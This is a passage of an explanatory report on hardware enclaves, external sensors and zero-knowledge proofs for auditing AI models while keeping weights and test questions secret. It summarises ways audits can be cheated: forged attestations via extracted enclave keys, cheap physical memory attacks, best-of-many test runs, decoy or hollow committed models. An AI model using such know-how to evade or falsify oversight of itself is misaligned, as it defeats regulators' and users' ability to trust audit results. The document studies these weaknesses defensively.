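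| Audit | The compressed copy, the test program and the test data | The hash of the compressed copy, a joint hash of the program and data, and the result | The hash of the compressed copy matches the one from the preparation |
| Use | The full or compressed model and a user's request | The hash of the model, the request, the answer and the audit result | The hash of the model matches one from an earlier stage |

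The preparation stage compresses the model because enclaves may have too little memory for the original. The program inside the enclave quantises the model, storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. It then hashes both versions, signs the pair of hashes and returns the compressed model to the developer in encrypted form. Outsiders can use the signed hashes to confirm that the compressed model came from the original without seeing either.

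For the audit, a new enclave starts with new keys. The developer uploads the compressed model, and the auditor uploads a test program and test data that a regulator has already agreed to. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops a malicious model or test program from altering the measurements. The enclave then releases one aggregate result, such as a failure rate, and shuts down.

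The paper's text describes a signature that covers the result, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. This is probably an oversight. A real system would have to sign the result too, or someone could attach a better score to a genuine attestation.

The enclave publishes the result and the attestation in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can delete or change an entry unnoticed. Schnabl and colleagues also want the enclave's software and build instructions published. Anyone can then check the audit without seeing the weights or the questions, but only the people who agreed to the questions know whether those questions were good.

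In the last stage, another enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model that will serve users, and the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match that of the audited model. Users receive each answer with a signed statement linking it to their request, the model and the model's audit score. If a hospital received a harmful answer, it could give a regulator this statement, which is much stronger evidence than a screenshot that the audited model produced the answer.

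The design also makes it harder to run a test repeatedly and report only the best run. Each enclave has new keys, so the auditor has to encrypt the requests again for every run, and the developer can't repeat the test alone. Someone who controls the machine or its network could still block an unwelcome result, and Schnabl and colleagues' protocol isn't designed to defend against attacks that only block the service. However, the enclave publishes its first attestation before it receives any secrets. If that attestation also goes into the log, a blocked run will appear as a start without a result, and the auditor can ask why.

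### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which runs on CPUs. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, news summarisation and toxic conversation. Because the model and the prompts were both public, the experiment tested whether the system works and what it costs, but not how well it keeps secrets.

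| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU that has no enclave. Isolation explains little of the enclave's higher cost, since the enclave was only about 10 percent slower than the same number of unprotected cores. It cost more than twice as much per token as the ordinary CPU mainly because it needed a larger rented machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave. The rest of the gap with the GPU comes from running a language model on CPUs.

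The 1-in-1,000 claim needs about 3,000 clean answers, not 500. At 100 tokens each, they would take about 45 hours and $17 in the enclave, or 25 minutes and $0.36 on the GPU, not counting the time to read the requests. Both costs are negligible in an audit that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the 45-hour wait is tolerable.

The delay becomes an obstacle with models that reason at length before they answer. If each answer used 10,000 tokens, the same 3,000 requests would take the enclave about six months and the GPU under two days.

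Compression is a less visible drawback. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Without an enclave, the compressed model scored 48.6 and 52.6 percent in two other runs, so the enclave didn't cause the lower score. The GPU run also used different software settings, which may explain part of the gap. On the toxicity benchmark, the two versions gave toxic answers in 2.4 and 2.6 percent of cases, or 12 and 13 answers out of 500. Each rate is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points, which is 13 times the failure rate that the invented developer claims. A comparison of this size would not show whether compression had raised a model's rate of harmful answers from 0.5 to 1.5 in 1,000, or lowered it by the same amount.

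Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to serve the full model based on an audit of a compressed version. The attestation proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. To support a claim about rare failures, the developer should either serve the compressed model or have the full one audited, which usually requires GPUs.

### Enclaves on GPUs

A GPU in confidential mode works with a protected CPU. The CPU's memory is encrypted, and so is the traffic between the two chips. On the NVIDIA chips studied in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), the GPU's own memory is unencrypted, but a hardware barrier blocks outside access to it. Calculations within the GPU therefore run at almost full speed. On NVIDIA's recent B300 chip, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the basic operation of language models, at 99.8 percent of its normal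 speed.

The delays occur when data or instructions pass between the CPU and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending one instruction to a B200 chip took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. One popular program for running models sends about 185 instructions in each step, which generates one token for every conversation it is handling. Confidential mode therefore adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. In a synthetic test, bundling all the instructions for a step into one package cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

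How much speed a protected model loses therefore depends heavily on its software. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary, tested an older chip on Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, but these are percentages of the slower, confidential speed. As percentages of the normal speed, which the other measurements use, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

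| Measured by | Hardware and model | Loss in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100; 7 and 30 billion weights | 15 and 17.5 percent |
| Yin and Wang | B300; several models | 13 to 27 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200; 8 billion weights, standard software | 34 to 39 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200; 72 billion weights, adapted software | Usually about 1 percent, 6.5 at worst |
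| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s; 229 billion weights, adapted software | About 3 percent, but 14 with short answers |
| NVIDIA | B300; 397 billion weights, adapted software | 1 to 7.5 percent |

NVIDIA makes the chips, and Asad, Grunseid, Yin and Wang work for companies that specialise in confidential computing, so they all have reasons to prefer low figures. But they did publish the unflattering results for standard software, and the large differences between rows have a plausible physical explanation. Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot, one of the machine's start-up protections, switched off, so their speed results don't describe a fully secured machine.

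Audits can be among the workloads that secure hardware slows most. When a model is spread over several chips, the chips must exchange a lot of encrypted data to read a request, and a short answer spreads that delay over few tokens. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4 percent with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers. The loss would probably be larger still with the auditor's 100-token answers. Sending requests one at a time can also be slow. Tinfoil (2026), another company in this business, found that the wait between tokens more than doubled when a chip handled few requests at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the penalty on one H200 chip shrank as batches and inputs grew. An auditor who already has all 3,000 requests can send them in large batches.

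Even the worst slowdown in the table would be acceptable for an audit. A GPU that lost 39 percent of its speed would need 41 minutes instead of 25 for the 3,000 short answers, raising the cost from about $0.36 to about $0.59. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to have an overhead "as small as 5×". The overhead measured since then is well below that, and the full model can run without compression if it fits in memory.

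Loading a model into the protected GPU can take longer than expected. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load an open model with about 120 billion weights using standard software, and 8.4 seconds after rewriting the loader. Loading, start-up and attestation each happen only once per run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long start-up and attestation take.

### Can the largest models run in an enclave?

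Memory used to be the main obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs could not work together, but now they can. NVIDIA's first solution, which became generally available in 2025, joined eight Hopper-generation GPUs, such as the H100, and the switches connecting them into one protected machine. It did not encrypt traffic between the GPUs, so all eight had to be assigned to a single customer. The newer B200 and B300 encrypt that traffic, and up to eight of them can form one enclave.

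Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes, so the two-terabyte model that would need at least 25 H100s would just fit on them, with some 300 gigabytes left for the conversations it was processing. The largest model in the measurements above had only 397 billion weights, or roughly 0.4 terabytes.

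Models of several terabytes need more chips. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company lists as in full production, is a cabinet-sized system in which 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form one protected domain. If each GPU had as much memory as a B300, the cabinet would have about 20 terabytes. The independent tests described here stop at eight chips, so someone other than NVIDIA needs to check its claims that the larger system runs at nearly normal speed.

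Attestation gets harder as the system grows, because the verifier needs evidence about every chip and how the chips are connected. In June 2026, the programme of a confidential computing conference listed an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system (CC Summit, 2026). Yin and Wang found a gap on the B300. A customer can check the CPU and the GPUs, but the attestation does not cover the software that manages the switches or the routes it sets up between GPUs, both of which the machine's owner controls.

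Spreading a model over several separate machines is harder still. In ordinary AI clusters, a GPU can send data straight to the network, but Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this on current hardware, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends over the slow encrypted path. They did not measure the slowdown. A coming standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and software on the system they tested did not yet support it.

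*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that enclaves are typically unsuitable for practical, large-scale training and use of the most powerful models. An audit is less demanding than a commercial service because it needs only one copy of the model and can run overnight. By late 2026, an enclave audit of a model of up to about two terabytes looks like an engineering project using hardware that customers can already buy. Auditing larger models this way depends on systems that outsiders have barely tested. The biggest public step so far is the single-chip Gemini trial.

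The commercial incentive to close this gap may come from uses other than auditing. NVIDIA has published a reference design that lets AI companies run their models on customers' machines without revealing the weights. An auditor could use the same design to run the test on its own machines instead of the developer's. The developer would then have to worry about the auditor's physical access to the chips.

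Signed answers for ordinary users, the last stage of the Cambridge design, are further from common use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of techniques for governing AI models while people use them, finds that neither Google's nor Amazon's main model service offers attested answers through its customer interface, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature. It rates the technique "near-term" because the hardware is ready and companies could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years.

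Signing every answer separately with the hardware's key would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the weights once at start-up and covering a whole batch of answers with one attestation. The hardware can also attest to a second key inside the enclave, which the program can then use to sign later answers much faster.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers part of this. It runs a language model in a protected machine and publishes a policy that anyone can check. The policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions.

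## What if the hardware, its maker or its owner cannot be trusted?

A published policy like Microsoft's lists the software that should be running, but customers still depend on hardware to measure what is running and sign the measurement. At least five parties could make that signature worthless. The chip's designer could leave a flaw or a hidden way in. The factory could alter the design or copy the secret keys. Anyone who holds the manufacturer's master signing key could certify a fake chip as genuine. Whoever writes the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, could make a mistake in the code that measures and signs. Anyone with physical access could open the machine and attach equipment.

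One company can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA designs its GPUs, certifies their keys and runs a service that checks their attestations, so a verifier who distrusts NVIDIA gains little from a valid signature.

Audits are a particularly hard case for enclaves because a party with a stake in the result may have physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that manufacturers designed server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the machines. That suits a hospital renting a machine from a large cloud company, which has little to gain from spying on one customer. But an audited developer may own the machine, have sole access to it for years and lose a product launch if the test goes badly. If the test runs on the auditor's machine instead, the auditor could try to extract the weights. A rented cloud machine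 is safer for both, unless the cloud company has a stake in the result, as Google did in the Gemini trial.

### What researchers have broken

Since 2024, researchers have published a series of attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. NVIDIA's GPU enclaves work with these processors, so the attacks also matter for large models.

Some attacks use side channels, which are clues that a computation leaks, such as its timing or pattern of memory use. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that researchers had recovered secret signing keys this way. *TDXRay* (2026) studies what a machine's owner can learn about an Intel enclave by watching it from outside. It notes that most services exclude side channels from their threat model, the list of attacks a design is meant to resist, which leaves application developers to deal with them.

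Other attacks tamper with the enclave's memory. One, StackWarp, could let someone who controls a server's main software run their own code inside an AMD enclave, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that another, Fabricked, worked every time without physical access. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a third, Mior, opened a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and also covers a side channel named Skyfall. Two more attacks require someone to install a cheap device in the machine. SecurityWeek covered one, Battering RAM, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents the other.

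The most damaging attacks extract the keys that sign attestations. Chuang's team could use such a key to sign a false statement about any software on any machine.

| Attack | Access and cost | What fails | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay (side channel) | Control of the server's main software | Secrecy | AMD: already documented, out of scope |
| Skyfall (side channel) | Control of the server's main software | Secrecy, on AMD | Update dated August 2026 |
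| StackWarp (tampering) | Control of the server's main software | Secrecy and honest running, on AMD | Rated medium severity; updates from July 2025 |
| Fabricked (tampering) | Control of the server's main software | Secrecy and attestation, on AMD | Firmware update |
| Mior (tampering) | As above, plus the start-up software and an add-in card | Secrecy, honest running and attestation, on AMD | Firmware dated August 2026; server makers due to get theirs in December |
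| Battering RAM (tampering) | Physical access and a $50 device | Secrecy and honest running, on older memory | Out of scope |
| DDRop (tampering) | Control of the software, one brief visit and $159 in parts | Secrecy, honest running and attestation on Intel; less on AMD | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (key extraction) | Physical access and under $1,000 in equipment | Attestation on Intel; secrecy on both | Out of scope |

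The cost of an attack matters as much as the flaw it exploits. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for an attack like TEE.fail would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that had every security update. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from another computer, while their own workload ran without any protection. The applications they broke included an interface to a language model.

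If the invented developer did this, it could read the auditor's 10,000 requests, delete the awkward ones and produce a validly signed report of four failures. None of these teams forged an actual audit, but the cost of the parts would hardly deter a developer facing a fine of $1 million.

Intel and AMD usually fix flaws that allow software attacks on their enclaves, although side channels are often an exception, but they regard physical attacks as outside what the enclaves promise. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel declined to list two similar attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advises anyone relying on an enclave to find out how well the machine's owner protects it. Intel also recommends a stronger memory protection mode on newer processors, but De Meulemeester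 and colleagues found that DDRop could still forge attestations with that mode on.

This position is defensible for a company that sells to cloud customers, and both manufacturers stated it before the attacks appeared. But it means that, even by the manufacturers' account, an attestation from a machine in the developer's building doesn't protect against the developer.

### Revoked keys and approved machines

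A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key so that verifiers reject anything signed with it, but someone has to discover the theft first. A developer who has faked an audit won't report it, and KU Leuven (2025) warns that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. If someone discovers the theft in September, a verifier still can't tell whether it happened before or after an audit from March.

An attestation includes details of the firmware, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack the latest fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that this check can fail on AMD's first generation of chips with this type of enclave. An attacker running old firmware can use software alone to extract the secret behind the chip's signing keys, and could then make the firmware appear up to date. The safest response is to refuse all chips from that generation.

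Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter check, in which users accept only specific processors they know to be in a secure place. Some services have begun to verify locations. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a random challenge from a server at a known site. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could show that a chip has not left a region, but not whether it is in a guarded cloud facility or in the developer's office across the street. A stolen key would also let a different machine respond to the challenge.

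### Running the audit on several makers' hardware

If a verifier suspects one manufacturer, the auditor could repeat the test on enclaves from other manufacturers and accept the result only if all the results agree. This makes forgery harder but makes a leak more likely. Suppose a cheat has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of three manufacturers' enclaves, and breaking into one doesn't help with the others. To forge the result, the cheat must break into all three, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. But breaking into any one of them reveals the weights and the requests, and the chance of that rises from 10 percent with one enclave to 27 percent with three.

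The gain would be smaller in practice because different makers' chips share weaknesses. DDRop and TEE.fail both affected Intel and AMD, and if every run used NVIDIA GPUs, a flaw in them would affect every run. Splitting the secrets among the machines would protect the secrets better, but this requires multi-party computation, which is too slow for large models. Repeating the test makes the most sense when the weights are already public, because then only the requests are at risk.

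### Seals and open designs

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responsive enclosure also responds to tampering by wiping its keys or disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Part II* that tamper evidence is enough for checking past work, but a promise about future work also requires tamper response.

A good seal could protect an audit result because the result concerns past work. The inspector would know which machine to examine and could void all its results if the seal were broken. But a seal can't restore secrecy. By the time anyone notices the damage, the developer may have copied the test questions, or the auditor may have copied the weights.

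Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs companies more than complying and an attack by a government leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. Ansari expects companies to rely mostly on software attacks, and considers it implausible that even a government would break into thousands of chips one at a time. This reasoning is weaker for audits, because the published physical attacks cost less than many laptops and a developer who wants to fake one test has to break into only one machine.

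Commercial chips are slowly gaining tamper resistance. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a layer of sensors on the back of a chip that stops the chip from starting if somebody interferes with it. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and cautions that the chips are not tamper-proof. They are meant for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, not for running the largest models. The sensor layer also covers the chip itself, whereas the device in DDRop sits outside the processor.

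Seals don't protect against a dishonest designer or factory. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves to enforce rules on AI. Anyone can check published software by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, but a chip can't be hashed. Publishing the chip's design lets outsiders look for flaws and hidden functions, but they still need to know that the factory followed it.

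Inspectors could scan a sample of chips and compare them with the design. If a random sample of 300 had no altered chips, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the chips are altered, by the rule used earlier for harmless answers. That would be useful for a treaty covering a million chips, but it would not protect an audit run on a machine the developer chose, because one altered chip would be enough to compromise the audit. The auditor should therefore choose the machine at random after the inspection. Automated comparison of a scanned chip with its design is still an open research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

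### Chips built to give guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, in a report commissioned by the British research funder ARIA. A FlexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor that monitors whether an AI chip's activity follows agreed rules and a secure enclosure that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The design would be open so that outsiders could look for hidden functions, and the processor would accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties had approved it.

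In the more robust version, the guarantee processor sits directly on the path that carries data in and out of the AI chip, so it can check the chip's work without relying on the maker to have built the chip's internals honestly. An ordinary enclave lacks this separation because the same chip does the work and attests to it.

Petrie and Aarne aim for the additions to raise costs by only 1 or 2 percent in typical cases, though they think companies might accept 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. Nobody has yet built the full design. Adding the parts to new AI chips could take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Engineers could fit the parts to existing chips sooner, for example by replacing the network card, but an attacker may find such additions easier to disconnect.

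Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, cites a slower estimate for measuring hardware built into chips, with 18 months to four years of development and about four more years before enough chips have it. If work had begun that month, the hardware would have been widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. The taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms, including these:

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Possible use in an audit |
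|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Checking seals and looking for added equipment |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse checks | Noticing large undeclared workloads |
| Attestation on commercial chips | Near-term | Supporting a result if somebody trusted guards the machine |
| Location checks by timing | Near-term | Showing roughly where a chip is |
| Attestation that withstands a determined owner | Needs research and development | Supporting a result from the developer's own machine |
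| FlexHEGs | Needs research and development | Checking work without trusting the AI chip |
| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative | None for a test of a finished model |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work rather than the judgment of a panel of engineers. Some of that reading is out of date because it assumes that enclaves can't span several GPUs.

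An audit could begin before the full lead time has passed. Rules that cover every large computing cluster require guarantee hardware in nearly all relevant chips, so their lead time includes the years needed to replace existing chips. The auditor of the 1-in-1,000 claim could use one purpose-built machine as soon as it existed. But proving that customers get the same model would require the hardware in every machine that serves them.

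### Sensors outside the chip

Power meters and network taps provide evidence that doesn't depend on the AI chip's own signature. A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which draws on 18 expert interviews, treats these devices as separate layers of verification. If one layer fails, another could still catch a violation.

Power meters can detect large computations. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. A test uses far less energy. On the GPU in the Cambridge experiment, generating 10,000 answers of 100 tokens would take about 83 minutes and, if the chip drew 700 watts, use about one kilowatt-hour. Even twenty secret repeats would be too small to notice in the electricity use of a 100-megawatt data centre, which uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. They would be easier to detect with a meter on a dedicated audit machine,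 which would show more than a day of work instead of 83 minutes.

Power meters can't show which model ran, because a cautious version of a model and a harmful one can have the same size and do the same arithmetic, and so use about the same power. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that combines them with other signals, such as network traffic, has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, which means about 50 wrong labels in 1,000 jobs even when users are honest. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

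A network tap records the data that chips exchange, and an analyst can compare the record with what the developer declared. This reveals more than a power reading, but a tap between chips would record nothing from a small model running on one chip. A tap on the machine's outside connection could count the requests going in and the answers coming out. Someone would still have to repeat part of the computation to check whether those answers came from the declared model.

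Baker and colleagues would also add up all declared work and compare it with the total estimated from sensor readings. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, a 5 percent error in that estimate could leave 500 chips' worth of undeclared work undetected. That would be enough to hide many repeated tests, though not the largest training runs. The researchers conclude that developers could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

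### A data centre that both sides guard

The sensor data contain secrets of their own and must be analysed on a machine that neither side controls. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that the parties secure together. Each side could inspect the equipment before installation, add its own locks and cameras, and keep a guard present whenever anyone opens a cabinet.

The same arrangement would suit an audit. The developer would bring the encrypted weights, the auditor would bring the encrypted requests, and neither could be alone with the machine. This addresses cheap physical attacks, which require unobserved access to the hardware. The audit would need little equipment, since eight of NVIDIA's recent chips can hold a two-terabyte model.

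The developer and the auditor would still have to agree on whose chips to buy. They could limit the damage from a hidden function in the chips by giving the cluster no outside connection and letting only the agreed result leave. A compromised chip would then have difficulty sending the model weights anywhere, but it could still falsify the count. The developer would also have to let the weights, its most valuable file, leave its building, or let the auditor put locks on a room there.

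People provide a further check that needs no new hardware. Installing a device requires an accomplice with access to the machine, who may reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

### Could the same hardware be used for surveillance?

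Hardware that lets an auditor verify what a computer ran could let a secret police force do the same. Some proposals would also let an outside authority control the computer. Ansari describes one in which a GPU would drop to 1 percent of its speed when its licence expired. Ansari warns that governments could use such powers to suppress open research, and that countries importing chips would resent giving exporters the power to shut them off. Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

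Supporters of verification reply that the proof can be voluntary and designed to reveal little. An enclave on the developer's machine doesn't have to report to anyone unless the owner asks for a signature. The signature can cover a single fact, such as a failure count of four or fewer, and the hardware can be built so that it can't send anything more. Baker and colleagues would also restrict oversight to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Gloria Z adds that companies already use enclaves to show customers that the company can't read their conversations, so the technology can protect privacy as well as threaten it.

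Voluntary participation is the first of these protections to disappear once a government can require the proof. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Its law doesn't call for hardware proofs, but a later law could. A developer could still refuse to produce the signature, but Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation.

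Narrow claims offer more protection only if someone limits how many questions can be asked and on what subjects. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one case among a million. Gloria Z suggests preventing misuse by requiring every request to a model to pass through approved filters and logging, without anyone reading private chats. A government could use the same arrangement to block criticism of itself, and use attestation to verify that the censorship was working.

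Limits built into the hardware offer the strongest protection, because a new law can't give an existing chip a function it lacks. FlexHEGs give up part of this protection because an update can add new rules. Requiring several parties to approve updates helps only if one government can't pressure them all. A government could also demand different hardware in the next generation of chips. Governments can exploit weaknesses in enclaves for surveillance too. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an attacker might reach a machine.

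The objection is therefore much stronger against guarantee hardware in every AI chip than against a single audit machine or a jointly guarded cluster. A government that seized the audit machine might learn about one model and one set of questions, but it could not see or shut down anyone else's computations.

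## Can proofs or repeated computation replace trust in hardware?

A chip with a hidden function can report a false count even on a machine that both sides guard. Two methods let a verifier check the count without trusting the machine that produced it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer's computer produces mathematical evidence that a secret model gave a certain result, and anyone can check this evidence on an ordinary computer. In recomputation, someone reruns part of the calculation on machines they trust and compares the results.

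### From secret weights to a public proof

Suppose the developer wants to prove how its secret model answered the auditor's 10,000 requests. The process has five steps.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. A typical method is to cut the file into pieces, hash each piece together with some random data, and then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left.
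2. The developer and the auditor agree on a set of equations that describe the model's arithmetic.
3. The developer runs the model on a request, records every intermediate number and commits to that record in the same way.
4. The software hashes the commitments to get a random challenge, and the developer calculates a proof that the record passes a test based on that challenge.
5. Anyone who has the commitment, the request and the answer checks the proof.

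Language models consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which are easy to write as equations. If a small part of a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, the equation is *y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. For other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, the proof shows that the input and output appear side by side in an agreed table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) counts more than a billion equations for one pass through GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million weights, and therefore proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes.

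Checking takes much less work than running the model, because a random test can expose an error anywhere in a large calculation. Suppose each table of numbers has 5,000 rows and columns, and the developer claims that multiplying tables *A* and *B* gives *C*. Repeating the calculation takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes 75 million. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost always differ.

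With modern proofs, the checker doesn't need to see the tables. These proofs encode the record as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*<sup>2</sup> + 2*x* + 1, and compare them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the point comes from 2<sup>124</sup> possibilities, a false polynomial passes with probability at most *d*/2<sup>124</sup>. The random point, called the challenge, has to come after the commitment, because a developer who knew it in advance could choose a false polynomial that passes there. Calculating the challenge from the commitment enforces this order.

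The equations can also have loopholes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that fast proof systems do arithmetic like a clock, starting again from zero after about two billion. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2 because 14 and 2 count as the same number, so a cheat could use a wrong number that differs from the right one by a full turn. The equations must therefore also limit the size of every number.

### What the proof hides and what people still have to agree

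A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the auditor and everyone else, but the developer still sees the auditor's requests because its computer needs them to run the model. An auditor relying on this method can therefore use its 10,000 secret requests only once.

Allen and colleagues note that people often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short. Sable, a proof system from MoonMath.ai, is not zero-knowledge and is not presented as such. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights. An audit with one proof for each of 10,000 requests would produce more than half that number, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

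The proof shows that the committed model gave these answers, but people still have to decide whether the requests were good and which answers count as harmful. If another language model marks the answers, it needs its own commitment and proof. The auditor could also mark the answers personally, since they are not secret.

Someone also has to vouch for the commitment. A developer could commit to an unusually cautious model and prove true statements about it. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, warns that a customer who gets the commitment only from the service being examined cannot independently identify the model. A proof would also be valid for a model that looks large on paper but whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns that need little computation. Song (2026) cites this attack, called Hollow-LLM, in *FlashProve-Next*.

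The developer must not choose the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. Otherwise the developer could rerun each request until the model happened to refuse, and prove only that run. In Solberg's design, the random numbers depend on a value from the client, which in an audit would be the auditor.

### From image classifiers to 400 billion weights

In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues showed how a developer could prove a model's score on a stated test while keeping the model secret. They used fairly small models. In the same year, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica, Kang and colleagues extended the idea to training in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. In their method, the developer commits to the training data and the weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and then proves each answer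 to questions such as whether the data contain a certain copyrighted work. They demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

Language models were much harder. Kang's group built a compiler, ZKML, that turns existing models into equations. According to Song, it took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In 2025, a newer compiler from the group handled Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, but took about 2,646 seconds per token, according to *DiFR* (2025). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a more specialised system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds on the same model.

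On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them to produce each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds.

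| System | Weights | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One pass through the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | Up to 1,024 tokens | 59 seconds alone, about 9 in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
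| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | Random parts of one short answer | 570 seconds | 8.4 MB | 11 seconds |

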